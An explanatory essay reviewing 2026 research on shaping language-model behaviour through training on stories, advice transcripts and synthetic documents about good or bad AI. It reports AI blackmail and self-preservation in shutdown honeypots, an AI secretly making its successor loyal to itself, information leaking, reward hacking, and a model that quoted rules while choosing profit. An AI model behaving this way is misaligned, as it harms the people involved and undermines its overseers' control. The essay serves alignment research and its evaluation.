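| Refusals with more ethical reasoning | about 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of refusals with ethical reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

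The difference between 15 and 3 per cent is the main evidence for the claim that reasons matter more than correct actions. Kutasov and colleagues found similar results when they cut every set to 8,000 transcripts, so the difference did not come from having more examples.

The advice set is more surprising, because the user has the dilemma and Claude only advises. In one conversation, a security specialist for an electricity grid wants to let automatic defences affect more of the network without human approval. Claude asks what caused an earlier accident in which an automated response cut off 47,000 customers. It suggests ways to speed up approval and says the people responsible for the grid should set the limit. Training on such conversations worked as well as training on the larger set of refusals, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The report's introduction gives the resulting misconduct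 rate as zero, but its later comparisons imply about 1 per cent. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader test of conduct, whereas training on near-copies of the honeypots carried over less well.

In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each reply using the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, training on the advice reduced misconduct only to 19 per cent, not far below the rate for the untrained model.

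Besides changing the reasons, the instructions and the rewriting may have made the replies more cautious, more honest or more willing to leave decisions to people. A stricter experiment would keep the refusals the same and replace the reasons with bad ones of equal length, such as that blackmail is risky because Kyle might call the police. A model trained on these replies would behave just as well if practice at deliberating is enough, and worse if the moral content of the reasons matters.

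*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports a related result in the opposite direction. Training Llama 3.3 on artificial transcripts of tool use raised the rate at which it leaked information from 4.6 to about 24 per cent. Filtering out the harmful actions beforehand made no meaningful difference. Something else in the transcripts must have affected the model, though the experiment does not show that it was the reasons for acting.

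### Building models that have read different things about AI

Anthropic's researchers could not change the text Claude was first trained on. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch so that they could control this text. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most text about AI, along with text about sinister non-human intelligences such as HAL 9000. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. These documents described AI systems behaving well for one model and badly for the other.

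The documents were written as research papers, news reports, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film plots, so only some were stories. Each described an AI's situation, what it chose to do, and why it avoided the alternative.

Tice and colleagues then asked the models 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. One group of questions came from articles and similar sources, and the other came from a textbook. The researchers had written the synthetic documents around the situations in the first group only.

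| What the model had read | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most AI content removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a very large effect, which extended to textbook questions that the researchers had not used to write the documents. These questions had the same format and came from the same field as the ones they had used, so this is fairly narrow generalization. Documents about badly behaved AI had a much smaller effect, and none on the textbook questions.

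Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training in conversation, some of it on safety. The benefit of the good examples lasted. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had read them made bad choices on 9 per cent of the article questions, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The harm from the bad examples did not last in this main experiment, and the model that had read them did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Some harm did remain in other versions, where the models read the bad examples only towards the end of their original training.

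Good examples also worked when they were added late. One model was trained on about a tenth as many of them, at the end of its original training. After the conversation training, it made bad choices 15 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for a model trained on the examples throughout. A developer could therefore train an existing model on such documents without rebuilding it. However, the models were far smaller than commercial ones, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task.

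### Huckleberry Finn with a helpful AI

Tice and colleagues also tested two fiction-only collections, with help from the Hyperstition project. *Hyperstition* is the idea that writing about something can help make it real. The worry is that writing about treacherous AI makes real AI treacherous, and the hope is that kinder stories would have the opposite effect.

Aaron Silverbook, who started the project, first released 5,000 AI-written novels that retell existing plots with a kind AI character added. In the new *Huckleberry Finn*, the AI companion "doesn't turn evil in the third act". He then planned stories about an invented kind of being, an angel-like helper that loves humanity and keeps to Anthropic's constitution under pressure. The stories would name these beings with a symbol new to the model's vocabulary, so unlike "AI", the name would have no associations with killer robots. Researchers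 could then tell a model that it was one of these beings and see whether it behaved like one.

Silverbook wrote beforehand that he didn't really expect this to work. Tice and colleagues trained one model on 28,872 stories about the beings and another on 5,219 texts that add a good AI to a classic plot. Neither collection worked nearly as well as the documents written around the test situations. But a model trained on the stories about the beings, and told that it was one of them, made fewer bad choices than the model trained on ordinary text.

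Even this mild success is hard to interpret, because Tice and colleagues had removed most discussion of AI from the other training text of the models in this comparison. In the main experiment, that removal alone reduced bad choices from 45 to 31 per cent. A better comparison would be with a model trained on the same filtered text without the stories about the beings.

Tice and colleagues suggest several reasons for the fiction's poor performance. Much of a novel is scenery, plot and other characters, so it contains less about the AI's conduct than a short article does. Small models may also fail to generalize from kindness in everyday scenes to decisions about deceiving their developers. Finally, the more successful documents may have worked largely because they resembled the test questions, which would make them more like practice questions than parables. A commenter on the forum version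 of *Alignment Pretraining* also suspected this.

Anthropic's stories did reduce misconduct in unrelated tests, but Claude is a much larger model, and the stories and tests were different. Training one model on both sets of stories and giving it both sets of tests would show which of these differences matters.

### Tests by other groups

Tice and colleagues published their documents, and OpenAI tested them in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), using a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its earlier reasoning models. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about good AI, another on the same number about bad AI, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason about mathematics, coding and other problems, with no safety training.

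On the original multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, documents about good AI and bad AI usually had about the same effect, and both copies did at least as well as the one trained on neither. In one of these tests, the documents about bad AI led to better behaviour than those about good AI. When the models had to carry out tasks, average results for the three copies did not differ significantly. The main exception was a blackmail test, where the copy trained on documents about good AI behaved better than the one trained on documents about bad AI.

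In June 2026, a team at Google DeepMind tried to train Gemini 3 Flash to have a list of good traits. Chat examples like Anthropic's advice set helped in all four tests, including one where the model plays a therapist and must not endorse a client's delusions. Training on documents such as emails, forum threads and blog posts eventually helped in most of the tests, but for weeks it had produced no benefit and had often damaged the model's other abilities. Early versions of the model could list the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

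The DeepMind team also describes a model that applied a lesson too broadly. They wanted it to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and gave it many sensible examples of this. It then asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?", because it hadn't learned when asking was appropriate. Similarly, a model that read only stories whose heroes make sacrifices could favor sacrifice in situations that don't call for it.

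In September 2026, Baines, Bostock and colleagues published *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, a test from outside the large companies. They invented a world in which an AI assigns trading voyages to ships' crews. Under a set of rules called the Charter, each voyage should go to a qualified crew that has had few voyages that year, but the AI could instead choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained models on documents, not stories, about AI dispatchers that follow the Charter, and then on 8,192 examples in which the Charter's choice was also the cheapest.

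When profit and the Charter later conflicted, one model followed the Charter 90 per cent of the time. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples (2 per cent) with ones where the dispatcher chose profit over the Charter. A model trained on this set followed the Charter only 13 per cent of the time, though in conversation it could still state the rules and endorsed them about as often as before. Baines and colleagues ran most versions only once and in an artificial setting. Still, a developer who trains a model on admirable stories and then on a great many commercial tasks may easily include a few examples that reward the opposite behaviour.

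Another test from the same month concerned *reward hacking*, which means exploiting a flaw in a task to score well without doing it properly. Models that learn to do this can start misbehaving in other ways too. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to prevent this spread by giving a model about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. According to the paper's full title, the documents did not prevent it. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their own methods would prevent reward hacking either.

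### Whether fiction caused the misconduct

When Anthropic publicised its report, it claimed more than the experiments showed, saying it believed Claude's blackmail originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Simon Lermen objected in *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* (2026) that the report does not establish this.

Lermen accepts that models pick up behaviour from characters in their training text, but he points out that the characters need not be AIs. Claude's training text may have included many stories in which one person blackmails another, and Claude may have behaved like a disgruntled employee about to lose a job. The test also resembles a plot in which an affair appears early so that somebody can use it later. Another possibility is that further training gave Claude a weak tendency to seek power. Stories about good AI could have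 outweighed any of these causes, so their success does not show what the cause was.

Others replied that the results are still evidence. They argued that if changing a model's early expectations changes its behavior after further training, those expectations matter, and frightening stories about AI are a plausible source of them. Their argument is reasonable, but it supports a weaker claim than Anthropic's.

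The experiment by Tice and colleagues addresses the cause more directly, because removing text about AI reduced bad choices. But the filter removed many kinds of AI content, including factual writing, so the result doesn't show that removing fiction in particular caused the improvement. Adding documents about bad AI caused little harm, and in the main experiment the harm was temporary. To test the claim about fiction, the researchers could remove only stories about evil AI from one model's training text and only stories about human blackmailers from another's, then give both models the email scenario.

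Lermen also calls the theory convenient for an AI company, because it seems to shift responsibility from the company to the people who wrote novels or warnings about AI. He thinks the company would be responsible anyway, since it chooses the training text. He also expects that a highly capable AI with bad goals could work out that power is useful without getting the idea from a story.

Anthropic also has an interest in its methods succeeding, and it designed the training, ran the tests and reported the results. Claude wrote or revised much of the training text. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may miss some kinds of misconduct and that other developers may get different results. Outsiders have tested related methods on other models, but a direct check would require Anthropic to let them repeat the story experiment on Claude, using tests Anthropic had not chosen.

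### Analogy, expectation or moral reasoning

If a model reasoned by analogy from one of these stories, it would have to match Kyle's emails to the story's events and carry over what the hero did. Researchers cannot watch this happen as they could with a story library, because training changes numbers throughout the model and leaves no separate copy of each story to search. But they can check whether stories work better when their structure matches the test.

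Tice and colleagues' documents did better than the fiction, but this does not establish that analogy was the reason, because the documents resembled the questions in almost every way, including subject and wording. Anthropic's results are evidence against the stories working by close analogy, since many of the later stories were about difficult conversations and contained little that resembled a shutdown, a secret or a threat.

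Analogy is a more plausible explanation for the advice set. This set differs from the honeypots mostly on the surface, although Kutasov and colleagues stress the differences. In the advice set, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and Claude explains why this would be wrong. In the honeypots, Claude itself has such an opportunity. A reasoner who put Claude in the user's place could apply the same conclusion to Claude. To test this, the researchers could write equally thoughtful advice on dilemmas with no rule to break, such as whether to move abroad for work or stay near an ageing parent. If this reduced blackmail just as much, the matching structure would not explain the improvement.

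A changed expectation about how AI characters behave explains the story results better than analogy does. This explanation doesn't require a story to match a dilemma, only that the model plays an AI in both. It also fits the effect of Claude's name, and it was the idea behind the invented beings. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Compassion in Machine Learning*, report a related result. Models trained on documents that linked concern for animals to the AI assistant itself were much better at noticing animal welfare and taking it into account.

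OpenAI's results are hard to reconcile with this explanation. If a model takes its behaviour from the AI characters in its training data, 230,000 documents about bad ones should make it behave worse. Yet in most of the conversation tests, the model trained on those documents did as well as the model trained on documents about good ones. OpenAI suggests that both sets may have made questions of good conduct more prominent. The blackmail result does fit a change in the model's expectations of AI characters, but that was only one of several tests. Researchers could learn more by giving Anthropic's story-trained model different names in the honeypots. If the stories changed its expectations of AI characters in general, it should behave better under every name.

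The strongest evidence for the third explanation, that models learn to reason about right and wrong, comes from the transcripts with explicit reasons and the rewritten advice. After the advice training, one model in the blackmail test listed its options, rejected the threat as a violation of Kyle's privacy, and accepted the shutdown as a legitimate decision. But the reasons a model gives may not have produced its choice. Some models that Baines and colleagues trained quoted the Charter in their reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

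The stories and the advice may have worked differently. The best available explanation for the stories' effect is that they changed the model's expectations, while the advice could have taught it a principle or given it cases for analogy. None of the experiments shows a model applying the lesson of a particular story.

### New stories for one company's principles

A cultural narrative has usually passed through many tellers, who could change it, argue about its point or stop telling it. Anthropic's stories come from a few models working from one company's constitution, and they could last without anyone liking them. The stories in these experiments that came closest to inherited ones were classic plots with a kind AI added, but Tice and colleagues were testing the effect of the added character rather than the lessons of the original stories, such as *Huckleberry Finn*.

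The instructions for Anthropic's synthetic documents call for a range of tones, including some writing that criticises the constitution. But any words quoted from Claude must fully agree with the constitution, and another step removes documents that fit it poorly. The training can therefore make a model more like the character Anthropic has described, but it cannot show whether that character is good, since a company with worse principles could use the same method.

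The forum post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* (2026) also raises the worry that more capable models may recognise that the stories are fabricated, since nothing else in their training text refers to them, and may come to distrust the people who made them. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replies that developers need not deceive the model and could say openly that the stories are synthetic and what they are for. The commenter doubts that this would make the training less effective, citing earlier research in which the apparent reliability of a document's source made little difference to what models learned from it, but accepts that future models may respond differently.
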